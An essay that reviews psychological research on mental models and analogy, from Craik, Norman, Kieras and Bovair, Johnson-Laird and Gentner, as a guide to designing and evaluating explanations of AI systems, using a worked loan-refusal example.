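# Mental models and analogies as guides to explaining AI systems

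## What an explanation of an AI system is meant to change in the user's mind

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they can run in their head to predict what it will do. People have mental models of thermostats, tax rules and search engines, and they often build new ones by analogy from something familiar. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use those systems or are affected by their decisions. Some of its researchers use the psychology of mental models and analogy to work out what an explanation should contain and how to tell whether it worked.

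People need explanations of these systems because of how engineers build them. A programmer who writes a rule by hand can usually say what it is for. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts many numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes down a reason for any particular output. The resulting model may still be simple enough to follow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for a US defence research programme, gives the example of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Managers who rely on it can understand it and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators. They cannot do this with a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of calculation.

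Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) that even data experts often regard such models as black boxes. They attribute much of the trouble to the hand-off from engineer to user. An engineer delivers a ranked list of influential variables and believes the job is done, but the clinician or road-safety manager who receives it wants to know why one variable outranks another and how the prediction would change if somebody intervened.

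Mueller and colleagues report that the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguished four complaints about algorithms, of which complexity is only one. An algorithm may be secret, or it may be too complex for a layperson. It may reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions from information that looks justifiable. Or people may understand well how it works and still want to know how it is consistent with the law or morality. Describing the mechanism helps with complexity but does little for someone who already understands the mechanism and objects to it.

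### Five kinds of explanation and one refused loan

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for this. A concept-level explanation names human concepts the output depended on, such as "streaks in the lesion" for a system that classifies photographs of skin. An example-based explanation shows other cases the system treats as similar to the one at hand, or near neighbours it treats differently. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses how such explanations could serve people who want to understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a different decision next time. A rule gives conditions under which the system produces a certain output.

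Lending is a natural place to compare them, because US law requires creditors to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Take an invented classifier that looks at two numbers, income and debt, both in thousands:

score = income − ½ × debt; approve if the score is at least 30

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 40 − 15 = 25, and the classifier refuses the loan. With a debt of 20, the same applicant would score 40 − 10 = 30, and the classifier would approve the loan.

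| Kind of explanation | What the lender could tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Our average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, and scores 40. Your income took 10 points off that, and your debt took off 5." |
| Concept-level | "You have too little income to spare once we allow for your debt." |
| Example-based | "We also refused someone with an income of 42 and a debt of 32. We approved someone with an income of 41 and a debt of 20." |
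| Counterfactual | "If your debt had been 20, we would have approved the loan." |
| Rule | "We approve a loan when income minus half the debt is at least 30." |

All five statements are true of the classifier, but they leave the applicant with different ideas about it, some of which are wrong.

The attribution's numbers depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Lenders generally identify the principal reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the population average, according to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020). In the table, that comparison makes income the main reason. If the lender instead compares the applicant with people who have the same income of 40 but a debt of 10, and who therefore score 35, income contributes nothing and debt accounts for the whole gap of 10 points, even though the classifier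 and the applicant are the same. The online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* accordingly lists a carefully specified reference population among its conditions.

A different risk with the concept of "income to spare" is that the applicant will replace it with the debt-to-income ratio, which many borrowers have heard of. The applicant's ratio here is 75%, and they could easily conclude that 75% is too high. But someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 75 has the same ratio, scores 62.5, and gets the loan.

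The counterfactual is the most practical of the five for this applicant, who now knows what to do, but it is one of many possible counterfactuals. An income of 45 with the debt unchanged would also have been enough, as would an income of 42 with a debt of 24. An applicant who hears only about the debt may conclude that the lender rejects anyone with a debt above 20, when the classifier approves a person with an income of 60 and a debt of 40. The two examples in the table could lead to the same mistake.

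Only the rule answers all these questions, and the lender can state it in one line only because the classifier is tiny. For a large network, a rule short enough to read will usually cover just some of the cases, just as "at an income of 40, we refuse any debt above 20" is correct but doesn't help applicants with an income of 50.

### Why the change has to happen in the person

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as something computed from the input and the system's prediction. They prove that a perfectly rational agent would get the same expected score on a decision with or without the explanation, if the agent sees the input and the prediction and already knows how both relate statistically to the true state of affairs. This is because anything computed from the input and the prediction adds no information to them. Anyone who believes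 that explanations help people must therefore assume that people fail to extract all the information in the input, and that an explanation can help them do so. Few would dispute this assumption, but it means that a designer needs some account of what goes on in the user's head.

Most of this research goes back to *The Nature of Explanation*, in which the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) divided the way thought predicts events into three steps. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and then translates the result back, for example by building a bridge from a design or recognising that a predicted event has happened.

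Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of various frequencies so that its output followed the water level at a given place. Craik considered it a model because it shared a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered. He proposed that the nervous system also models the world in this way. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise, much as an engineer tests a bridge in thought instead of sending a train over it. Craik presented this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence scanty. Later psychologists developed competing theories of how people run such models.

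The refused applicant who wonders whether to pay off 10 thousand of debt goes through Craik's three steps: put the new debt into numbers, apply whatever rule the lender seems to follow, and read the result as a yes or a no. An applicant who believes in a ceiling of 20 on debt gets the right answer this time. Craik wrote that any working model is in a sense an analogy and must break down somewhere, because it has properties that the real process lacks or lacks some that the real process has. The belief in a debt ceiling matches the classifier at an income of 40 but not at 60.

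### The system, the designer's account and the user's picture

Forty years later, Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* applied the idea to the design of machines. It distinguished three things that people tend to confuse: the system itself, the conceptual model and the mental model. The conceptual model is a description that a designer or teacher devises to help others understand the system, and it should be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model is what the user actually believes about the system. In the loan case, the system is the classifier running on the lender's computers, the conceptual model is the one-line rule, and the mental model is whatever the applicant has come to believe, possibly the debt ceiling.

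Norman added a fourth item, the scientist's own picture of the user's mental model. Every experiment on explanations depends on this picture, since researchers can only infer a mental model from what people say and do. *How to Answer Why* (2020) points out that a count of correct predictions does not reveal which error in the mental model produced the wrong predictions. For example, an applicant who believes in the debt ceiling would pass a test made up entirely of people earning 40.

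Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. Their mental models were incomplete, and their ability to run them was severely limited. The models were also unstable because people forgot details, and they mixed up the features of similar machines. All of them pressed the CLEAR key before each new problem, often several times, even on calculators that did not need it. Some hit ENTER twice on another machine, and one person called this a superstition that felt more comfortable. Norman thought the habit was sensible because a single rule that is safe on every calculator saves people from having to remember what each one needs. A borrower who always applies on a Monday because a Monday application once succeeded is following a similar rule, with just as little trouble.

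Users do not simply adopt the designer's model because they never see it. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, argued that people form their mental model from the system image, which is everything about the system they come into contact with, including controls, displays, manuals, help screens and error messages. The designer can influence the user's model only through that image, and Norman warned that people do not always read the documentation. An explanation attached to a loan refusal is one more piece of the system image, and it has to compete with the application form, earlier refusals and whatever the applicant has heard about banks from other people.

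### From explanation to decision

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) offer a hypothesis about how explanations help users. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the AI system, and experience, including the system's explanations, refines it. The better model should then lead to better performance and to appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In a revised version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they kept their diagram of this process as a guide to what researchers should measure but conceded that it was "deficient" as a psychological model.

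Craik and Norman both took prediction to be the purpose of a mental model, so it belongs in the middle of the scheme:

explanation → better mental model → better prediction of the system → better decisions

A designer who adds an explanation to improve users' decisions is relying on every step between the explanation and the decision, and there is evidence of problems at each one.

An explanation can improve a user's mental model only if the user takes it in. In the two studies of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often did not consider the explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using a prototype that gave advice on shift plans. Participants valued the explanations and looked at them, but they looked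 less at the plan they were deciding on. Their acceptance of the advice and their confidence did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that participants had used the explanation for reassurance instead of checking. An explanation can also do harm when users take it in. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) cites earlier work on predictive algorithms in which persuasive explanations gave users mental models that encouraged over-reliance or too little trust.

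A better mental model may not lead to better predictions, because the user still has to apply it to a new case. Halving a debt and subtracting it is easy, but the calculation soon gets hard with more inputs. A 2018 survey, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, describes a game in which players became worse at predicting a model's failures as the data and the model grew more complicated. Users may not notice that their predictions are poor. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people work with a classifier that judged the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how correctly people predicted it. More randomness in the system made people's predictions worse but did not make the system feel less predictable. Psychologists knew of a related effect, the illusion of explanatory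 depth, well before anyone applied it to AI.

The step from predicting a system's output to making good decisions with it may be the weakest, though it looks the safest. A loan officer who can work out every score in her head can foresee every refusal without knowing which applicants would have repaid. Her knowledge becomes useful when she can see from it what the classifier leaves out. For example, if she knows that the score uses only present income and debt, she has a good reason to overrule it for an applicant who starts a better-paid job next month.

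Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from asking people to predict an AI's output carry over to decisions made with its help. They showed people 24 pictures of meals together with the output of a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one online experiment, participants predicted whether the AI would put a plate's fat content above a given percentage. In another, they made that judgement themselves with the AI's advice. Some explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four plates it considered similar. People predicting the AI's output preferred and trusted the similar plates. People making the decision preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they caught the AI's errors better with the similar plates. A designer who ran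 only the prediction study would therefore have misjudged which explanations decision-makers prefer, and one who then followed the decision-makers' preference would have chosen the explanations with which they caught fewer errors.

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reports that earlier research on computer use was divided on whether a good mental model improves performance. Newer evidence does not support a simple chain from explanation to better understanding to better decisions either. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted human decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. An average result like this doesn't show where the chain failed. Users may have skipped the explanation or inferred a mistaken rule from it, such as a debt ceiling, or they may have understood the system but had no independent way to tell its good advice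 from its bad.

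## How people reason with mental models

Psychology has two theories of mental models, and they give designers of explanations different advice. In 1983 Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a collection of papers called *Mental Models*, which included Norman's study of people using calculators. Its contributors studied what people believe about circuits, machines and other physical systems. In the same year Philip Johnson-Laird published a book with the same title about how people draw conclusions from what they read and hear. *Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) distinguishes the two theories. In the tradition of the 1983 collection, a mental model is lasting knowledge of what causes what in some part of the world. For Johnson-Laird it is a temporary representation in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

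### Running a device in the head

*Component Models Of Physical Systems* (Collins, 1985) describes people's models of physical systems as qualitative, meaning that they represent quantities as more or less, with few exact numbers. One of its examples is home heating, which the anthropologist Willett Kempton had studied by interviewing 42 Americans. Some thought of the thermostat as a valve, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others thought, correctly for most household systems, that the furnace runs at one rate and the thermostat only switches it on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

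Suppose two people come home to a freezing house and want it at 65°F. The first thinks the thermostat works like a valve and sets it to 70, expecting the furnace to work harder and reach 65 sooner. The second thinks it works like a switch and sees no point in setting it above 65, since the furnace gives out the same heat at either setting. Gentner reports that Kempton compared the two beliefs with records from real households. Some families moved the dial twice a day, as the switch belief suggests. Others kept adjusting it over a wide range, which uses a lot of fuel.

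One woman explained the thermostat correctly to Kempton, but when he asked about a very cold house, she said she might turn it up to 70 for a while to heat the house faster. An interviewer who had stopped after the first question would have credited her with the right model. Collins saw no contradiction between her two answers, because he thought people put their models together from parts. She had one belief about when the furnace switches on and a separate one about how hard it works.

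Gentner notes that as people get to know a system, they tend to recall what it did before instead of using a mental model to simulate it again. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of refusals may therefore predict the next one well without a mental model of how the classifier works.

### When it helps to know how a machine works

Understanding a machine seems bound to help people operate it, though almost everybody can make a telephone call without knowing what happens in the exchange. Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether it helps in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a report that became a journal article in 1984. They built a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push-buttons and four lights, and asked people to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for doing so, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.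 Some malfunctions had no remedy, and the right response to those was to report a failure and switch off.

Half of the forty learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a conceptual model, which presented the panel as the controls of a phaser bank, the energy weapon on the starship *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*. A diagram showed power flowing from the ship into a booster, then into two accumulators, and then from the accumulator the user had selected into the phasers. One light came on if the booster was working and another if the main accumulator was working, but the secondary accumulator had no light. This group had to answer every question in a quiz about the diagram before starting on the procedures. After that, both groups had the same training. They took two tests immediately and a third after a week.

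| | With the model | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Errors per procedure while learning | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair put the typical improvement at about 20%, but the difference in how often people used shortcuts was much larger. They had deliberately made some procedures wasteful. If the booster was broken, for example, people learned to go through the whole firing sequence before reporting a failure, even though the booster's light had been off since they switched on the power. Someone who knew what the light meant could skip the rest of the sequence.

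People took 1,141 seconds on average to learn the model, which then saved them only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. The model also made them more likely than the rote group to decide wrongly that the device could not work and never press the firing button. This mistake made up 28% of their errors, compared with 5% in the rote group. Kieras and Bovair concluded from the different pattern of errors that the *Star Trek* story had not simply made people try harder.

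To find out where the benefit came from, the researchers asked ten more people to work out how to operate the panel without being taught any procedures, thinking aloud as they did so. The five who had studied the model needed an average of 7.4 actions to find a procedure that takes at least seven. Four of the five who hadn't studied it began with the other normal procedure, which takes only five actions, but they needed an average of 26 to find it. In the first two rounds of malfunctions, 89% of button presses in the model group made sense given how the power flowed, compared with 50% in the rote group.

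People with the model explained their actions by referring to the machine's internal parts, saying, for example, that the booster was not passing on power. People without it tried the controls from left to right or tried every combination. Some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules, and one felt like throwing the machine out of the window. By the end, both groups were using equally efficient procedures, but the people with the model had not needed to search for theirs.

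Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model of a device helps only if people can infer from it what to do. The model can be shallow and incomplete as long as it is relevant to the task. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested this by separating the phaser story from the information about the controls. Thirty people again had to work out the procedures for themselves. Ten read the story together with an account of which control affected which component, and ten read the same account in neutral words, with a "pulser" instead of a phaser bank. Both groups needed 6.3 actions on average. Five people read a text of similar length about the physics of phasers, which left out the controls, and needed 17.7 actions. The other five read nothing about the workings and needed 24.3. People clearly benefited from learning what the controls affected, but not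 from the story.

The relevance of an explanation depends on what the person wants to do. An account of how engineers train a classifier would be useless to a refused loan applicant. It would help more to know that every 2 thousand of debt cancels out 1 thousand of income, because the applicant could then work out how much debt to pay off. A regulator looking for discrimination, however, may need the account of the training.

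The experiments were small, and the panel had only a few parts. Many AI systems have no diagram of this kind that anyone could learn in twenty minutes. Kieras and Bovair warned that a very complex system may need a model so complex that learning it brings no advantage.

### One model for each possibility

*Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes a theory in which people build a separate mental model for each distinct possibility that a description allows. Each model has, as far as possible, the same structure as the situation it represents. If people are told that A is to the left of B and B is to the left of C, they picture the three in a row and can see that A is to the left of C without applying rules of logic. A conclusion seems necessary to them if it holds in all their models, and possible if it holds in only some.

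The theory predicts that reasoning gets harder as the number of models grows. In one set of experiments, people read that Raphael was in Tacoma or Julia was in Atlanta, but not both, and that Julia was in Atlanta or Paul was in Philadelphia, but not both. These statements leave two possibilities. Either Julia is in Atlanta and neither man is in his city, or both men are in their cities and Julia is not in Atlanta. If "but not both" becomes "or both", there are five possibilities. Princeton students drew the right conclusion about 75% of the time when there were two possibilities and less than 30% of the time when there were five. Among the general public, the figures were just over 20% and less than 5%. The most common answers fitted only one of the possibilities. Johnson-Laird's rule of thumb is that people have difficulty with more than three models.

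People also save effort by including in a mental model only what is true in a possibility, not what is false in it. Johnson-Laird calls this the principle of truth. Leaving out what is false usually does no harm, but for some problems it leads nearly everyone to the same wrong answer.

Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999), in *Illusory inferences*, gave 16 Princeton students with no training in logic several problems about hands of cards. One problem joined two statements with the words "or else":

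- If the hand contains a king, it also contains an ace.
- If the hand contains no king, it contains an ace.

The students also learned that there was a king in the hand, and had to write down what followed, if anything. All 16 wrote that there was an ace.

Taken strictly, "or else" means that one of the two statements is true and the other is false. An if-then statement about a hand of cards is false only when the "if" part holds and the "then" part does not. That leaves four hands to check:

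| Hand | "If king, then ace" | "If no king, then ace" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | true | true | no |
| King, no ace | false | true | yes |
| Ace, no king | true | true | no |
| Neither | true | false | yes |

Neither of the two permitted hands contains an ace. Since there is a king, the hand must have a king and no ace, which is the opposite of what the students wrote. According to the theory, they pictured a king with an ace for one statement and an ace without a king for the other, then used the king to choose between the two pictures. They never pictured what would make one of the statements false.

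The same students answered two control problems that they could solve without thinking about falsity, and 88% of their answers to one and all of their answers to the other were right. They were no less confident on the illusory problems, where their confidence averaged 4.4 out of 5, than on the controls, where it averaged 4.3.

Johnson-Laird had discovered the illusion by accident. He had written a computer program that implemented his theory of reasoning, and for a similar problem it produced the conclusion that there was an ace. When the program also filled in the false cases, it classified this conclusion as invalid. He searched for a bug for some time before he worked through the problem by hand and found that the program was right.

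The students may have read "or else" as "and", which would make their answer correct. A colleague, Bonnie Meyer, repeated the experiment on a small scale with people who thought aloud, and warned some of them that the problems could be tricky. The warning slowed them down, but they still answered incorrectly. One of them said the answer seemed far too easy and suspected that something was wrong, but could not find the mistake.

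Newsome and Johnson-Laird (1996), in *An Antidote to Illusory Inferences?*, told people that only one of two statements was true: "There is a king or an ace or both" and "There is a queen or an ace or both." People judged an ace more likely than a king, but there cannot be an ace, because it would make both statements true. The problem did not use "if" or "or else", so it is hard to blame the wording for this mistake.

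The evidence that people make these errors is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of them. The review *Reasoning about possibilities* mentions a different account by Koralus and Mascarenhas. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2009) reduced the errors by having people make additional inferences.

### "Because" and "if only"

A lender can explain in two ways that it refused a loan because of the applicant's debt. The causal explanation, "We refused your application because your debt is 30," describes one possibility, in which the debt is 30 and the application is refused. The counterfactual explanation, "If your debt had been 20, we would have approved your application," brings to mind two possibilities, what happened and an alternative in which the debt is smaller and the loan is approved. Earlier eye-tracking research supports this difference. People looked at one picture on a screen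 when they heard a causal statement, but at several when they heard a counterfactual.

On Johnson-Laird's theory, a counterfactual explanation has the reader consider both what happened and what could have happened. The second possibility gives the reader more to reason with but also more to hold in mind, so counterfactual explanations could be either more useful than causal ones or more confusing. If a lender lists three ways the applicant could have got the loan, the applicant has four possibilities to consider, including the refusal, which is one more than people can comfortably reason with at once.

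Computer scientists had mostly been producing such explanations without testing how people responded to them. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, counted more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, and cited a review in which only 21% of 117 papers had tested anything on users. In their own experiment, 127 people used an app called SafeLimit, which judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. It applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, weight, sex, time spent drinking, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

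In the training phase, participants predicted the app's verdict for 40 people. After each prediction they saw the verdict, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4, while the causal group might read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the verdict for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

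Over both phases, the counterfactual group predicted 63.6% of the verdicts correctly, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. Warren and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to help people more than causal explanations because counterfactuals bring more possibilities to mind. The three groups' scores followed the predicted order, but the difference between the counterfactual and causal groups was too small to confirm the prediction.

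The groups differed much more in their opinions than in their predictions. The counterfactual group gave its explanations an average satisfaction score of 27.8, against 22.8 in the causal group, and also trusted the app more. The control group, which received no explanations, scored 25.9, not significantly different from either. The researchers suggest that the causal explanations were poorly received because they added nothing to what participants could already see, such as John's 4 units, which were listed in the table.

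With practice, people got better at predicting verdicts from categorical features (sex and a full or empty stomach), but not from numerical ones (units of alcohol, weight and drinking time), whichever explanation they received. Stomach fullness had only two values in the experiment, while drinking time had 60. The point at which a number changes the verdict also depends on the other features, just as the debt a lender will accept depends on the applicant's income. Income and debt are both numbers, so a loan applicant would have to learn from the harder kind of feature.

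Follow-up experiments at Trinity College Dublin in 2023 asked people to rate each explanation as they read it. In the first, 177 people saw 16 cases and then predicted the verdict for 16 new ones. Some used the alcohol app, and others used a made-up chemical safety app with the same cases under unfamiliar technical labels. People again preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations and again predicted equally well with either. Familiarity made a bigger difference to accuracy. People got 66% right with the alcohol app and 56% with the chemical one, where guessing would give 50%.

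In the next experiment, 173 people imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often overall, but they had this advantage only when the app's verdict was good news. When it was bad news, causal explanations worked better. In both situations, the better explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome, as in "you would have been over the limit if" and "you were over the limit because". Counting possibilities does not predict this reversal. The mention of danger may simply have caught people's attention.

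The last two experiments reversed every verdict and explanation, so that drinking less put people over the limit. Participants predicting the alcohol app's verdicts now got only 42% right, worse than guessing, while those with the chemical app got 52%. The alcohol group had just seen 16 examples of the app's behavior, but they predicted what a sensible app would do. Their confidence stayed high, probably because they were thinking about alcohol and not about the app.

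Byrne acknowledges in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* that people's preference for counterfactuals does not fully match how well they predict with them. Other researchers' findings are mixed. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) contrasts two studies. In one, counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but not accuracy. In the other, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably make them more confident.

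### Whether the idea is precise enough to guide design

Kieras complained in 1984 that, despite the interest in mental models, there were very few rigorous theories of how people use them. The complaint is even more apt when researchers use the term for AI explanations. An explanation that "improves the user's mental model" may teach the user what the system does with its inputs, or may just give the user one more possibility to consider. Designers who do not specify which of these they mean can claim success with almost any result.

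However, each theory is precise enough to make predictions that could prove false, as long as the theories are kept separate. Kieras wrote a program that contained the connections in the phaser diagram and rules for reasoning about power. It predicted that people would pause longer before actions that required more inference, and their response times matched this prediction. Johnson-Laird's program identified which card problems would mislead people and which similar ones would not.

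The two theories also lead to different designs. If applicants need to work out what would happen in new circumstances, Kieras's results favour giving them a rule that links income and debt to the decision, even if it takes some study. If they only need to read one letter correctly, Johnson-Laird's theory suggests presenting few possibilities and stating what is false, for example that the lender does not refuse everyone with a debt above 20. Both suggestions are extrapolated from experiments with phasers and playing cards, so a designer would have to test them on applicants.

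A designer also can't assume that readers will reason only from the explanation. Gentner cites evidence that long-term causal knowledge affects what people set up in working memory, even when they have to answer quickly. The people who used the upside-down alcohol app still reasoned from what they knew about drinking, even after reading 16 explanations of its verdicts.

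## How analogy carries knowledge from one subject to another

Reasoning from familiar things can also be useful, and teachers often rely on it. Nobody can see electricity, so teachers compare it with water flowing through pipes and hope that pupils will apply what they know about plumbing. Water is the base (the familiar thing) and electricity is the target (the thing pupils are trying to understand).

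### Matching relations

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that an analogy depends on the relations its two sides share, and that other similarities don't make it better. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Their differences in size, colour and substance don't weaken the analogy, and it wouldn't be stronger if both tended to be cylindrical. Likewise, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 is much more like 2 than like 200, because the second number in each pair is always twice the first.

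Gentner's structure-mapping theory separates attributes from relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation connects at least two, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". People who hear that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. If they hear that a star system in the Andromeda galaxy is like ours, they also carry over the attributes and expect a yellow, medium-sized star. A sunflower shares some of the sun's attributes but none of its relations, so comparing the two explains very little.

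In studies that Gentner summarised, people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb". They wrote mainly about relations, but not when they described the objects separately. They considered comparisons most apt when they had written the most about relations.

Structural alignment means matching two situations by the relations within them. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate it with the sentences "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Because the two chases match, the two chasers must correspond, and so must the two animals they chase. This rule, called parallel connectivity, pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. A second rule, one-to-one correspondence, allows each animal only one counterpart. Fluffy in the first sentence is already paired with Squeaky, so it cannot also be paired with Fluffy in the second, even though they are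 the same animal.

If we also learn that Fluffy hid because Fido was chasing it, we might conclude that Squeaky hid too. This is a candidate inference, a conclusion carried over from the base to the target, and it may be false.

People do not carry over every relation in an analogy. The sun is heavier and hotter than the planets, but only "heavier" is part of the usual comparison with the atom. Gentner explains this by systematicity, the preference for connected systems of relations over isolated similarities. Mass, distance and attraction depend on one another and together determine which body revolves around which, while temperature plays no part. If a planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

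The same preference applies when someone compares heat with water to explain why a warm house cools in winter. The listener may know that a container of water can have a lid and that puncturing the container lets water flow out. The second fact is more likely to carry over to the house because it includes a cause.

Systematicity depends on how a person's knowledge fits together, not on whether the conclusion is true. Gentner thought this was necessary because people could never learn anything surprising from an analogy if they carried over only what already seemed plausible. But false beliefs carry over as easily as true ones if they are equally well connected. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) therefore treats evaluation as a separate step, in which people check that the mapping is consistent and that the inference does not contradict what they know about the target. If they have a goal, they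 should also check that the inference is relevant to it.

### A program that compares water with heat

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, described a computer program that implements the theory. Gentner and Forbus show how it handles a comparison between two simple set-ups. In one, a pipe connects a large beaker of water to a small vial. In the other, a metal bar connects a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. The program starts with these facts:

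| Water (base) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial. | The temperature of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube. |
| The diameter of the beaker is greater than that of the vial. | |
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe. | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar. |
| The difference in pressure causes the flow. | |
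| Water is a liquid. | Coffee is a liquid. |

In the first stage, the program matches all statements that share a relation or attribute, without checking whether the matches are compatible. The difference in temperature matches both the difference in pressure and the difference in diameter, since in each case one quantity is greater than another. The two flows match, and so do the two liquids. The program also pairs the things involved in each match, such as the beaker with the coffee and the pipe with the bar. Many of these pairs contradict each other. For example, temperature is paired with both pressure and diameter, and the coffee with both the beaker and the water.

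The second stage sorts the matches into clusters, called kernels, that obey parallel connectivity and one-to-one correspondence. A kernel scores higher if it contains more statements and if they are more deeply connected. The kernel with the pressure difference and the flow scores 0.98. The other two, one with the diameters and one with the liquids, score no more than 0.02.

The program prefers the pressure match to the diameter match because pressure causes water to flow, and the flow of water corresponds to the flow of heat. The beaker's diameter is not connected to anything else in the program's knowledge. Without the link to flow, the pressure match would be no better than the diameter match, since each links one "greater than" to another and pairs the beaker with the coffee and the vial with the ice cube.

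In the third stage, the program starts with the best kernel and adds any others that are compatible with it. Here there are none. Temperature already corresponds to pressure, so it cannot also correspond to diameter, and the coffee already corresponds to the beaker, so it cannot also correspond to the water. The program then looks for anything in the selected part of the base that is missing from the target. It finds that a difference in pressure causes water to flow, and infers that a difference in temperature causes heat to flow, which was not among the facts about heat it started with. The inference happens to be true, but the program cannot check it.

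The outcome depends on how somebody describes the two situations. According to the theory, a student who thinks water flows because the beaker is wider would match temperature with diameter. In early work with the program, researchers mostly wrote the descriptions by hand, which gave them a lot of influence over the result. Over the past two decades, other programs have supplied most of the descriptions.

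Some evidence that people work in a similar way comes from metaphors. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" makes sense, but the reverse, "Some bulldozers are salesmen", does not. Gentner and Forbus report an experiment by Wolff and Gentner in which people judged whether such sentences were comprehensible. When they had half a second, they accepted the reversed metaphors as often as the normal ones, although they already rejected nonsense. With 1.6 seconds, they strongly preferred the normal ones. This fits the program, which aligns the two sides before it carries anything from one to the other.

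### Similarity, structure and purpose

In *The Analogical Mind*, Holyoak and Thagard (1997) argue that people drawing analogies are influenced by structure, by how similar the things themselves are, and by what they want the analogy for. One of their examples is Aaron, a two-year-old whose mother used to kiss his injuries better. When she said one morning that her hand hurt, he offered to kiss it. If he had gone by similarity between people, he would have matched his mother with herself and told her to kiss her own hand. He matched her with himself because she was now the one in pain. His wish to help probably explains why he thought of earlier injuries rather than earlier mornings when she had dressed him.

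Holyoak and Thagard's program, ACME, treats these influences as pressures that can outweigh one another. Each possible pairing is a unit in a network. Compatible pairings strengthen each other and rival pairings weaken each other, while two special units strengthen pairings that involve similar things or serve the purpose of the analogy. The program repeatedly adjusts all the units at once to find the pairings that fit together best. One thing can have two counterparts if both have enough support, which the structure-mapping engine does not allow.

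An experiment during the Gulf War of 1991 shows how similarity and structure can conflict. Spellman and Holyoak asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler, and to name the closest match in the Second World War for President Bush, the United States and several other countries. The United States of 1991 could correspond to itself or to Britain, which had opposed the aggressor early on. Most students who knew the basic history gave consistent answers, matching either the United States with itself and Bush with Roosevelt, or the United States with Britain and Bush with Churchill.

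In a second study, students first read a summary of the war that emphasised either Churchill and Britain or Roosevelt and the United States. The summaries were all factually correct, but they influenced which of the two answers students gave. Even when a summary presented Churchill as the most important leader and the United States as the most important country, students mostly kept each leader with his own country.

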